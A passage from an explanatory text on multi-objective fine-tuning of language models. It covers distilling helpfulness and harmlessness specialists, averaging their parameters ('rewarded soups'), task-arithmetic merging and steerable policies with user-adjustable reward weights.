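| Harmlessness specialist | 4.865 | 6.179 |
| SMOPD | 5.115 | 6.176 |

The student nearly matched each specialist on that specialist's objective and beat the equal-weight model on both objectives, so its gain was more than a different trade-off between them. Distillation without the equal-weight term gave a smaller gain. However, these tests used the same reward models as training, and the student needed three training runs where the equal-weight model needed one. With Llama-3.2-3B, both specialists did worse than the equal-weight model, and SMOPD's average was only 0.007 higher than that model's.

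Averaging the specialists' probabilities also has a drawback when the objectives call for different responses. If one specialist almost always begins with a refusal and the other almost never does, averaging trains the student to refuse about half the time. This resembles the half-and-half policy in the mathematical results, and the student may never learn to write the partial answer.

### Averaged parameters and adjustable weights

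A developer can also skip distillation and average the specialists' parameters directly. Ramé and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as "rewarded soups". With two models trained from the same start on one reward each, the combined parameters are

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

Once the two runs are finished, each new value of λ gives another model without further training. Exploring trade-offs therefore takes little extra compute, but the merged models can perform much worse than models trained for each trade-off, as in the SURF experiment.

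Averaging can still provide a good starting point. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) first merges its specialists with task arithmetic, which adds a proportion of each specialist's parameter changes to the starting model. When the proportions add up to 1, this is the same as averaging the specialists' parameters. The merged model then learns from the specialists by distillation, focusing more on domains where a specialist still performs better in automatic checks.

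Steerable policies take the weights as an input along with the prompt. During training, the developer varies the weights and rewards each response according to them. One model can then serve users who want different trade-offs, but its training run has to cover the whole range of weights. Lu and colleagues point out that both steerable policies and merged models usually rely on fixed linear combinations, so they have the same limits as a weighted sum.

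The effect of the weights is also still uneven, so a small change to one weight could give a user very different responses. If safety is one of the objectives, the developer also has to decide how low a user may set its weight.
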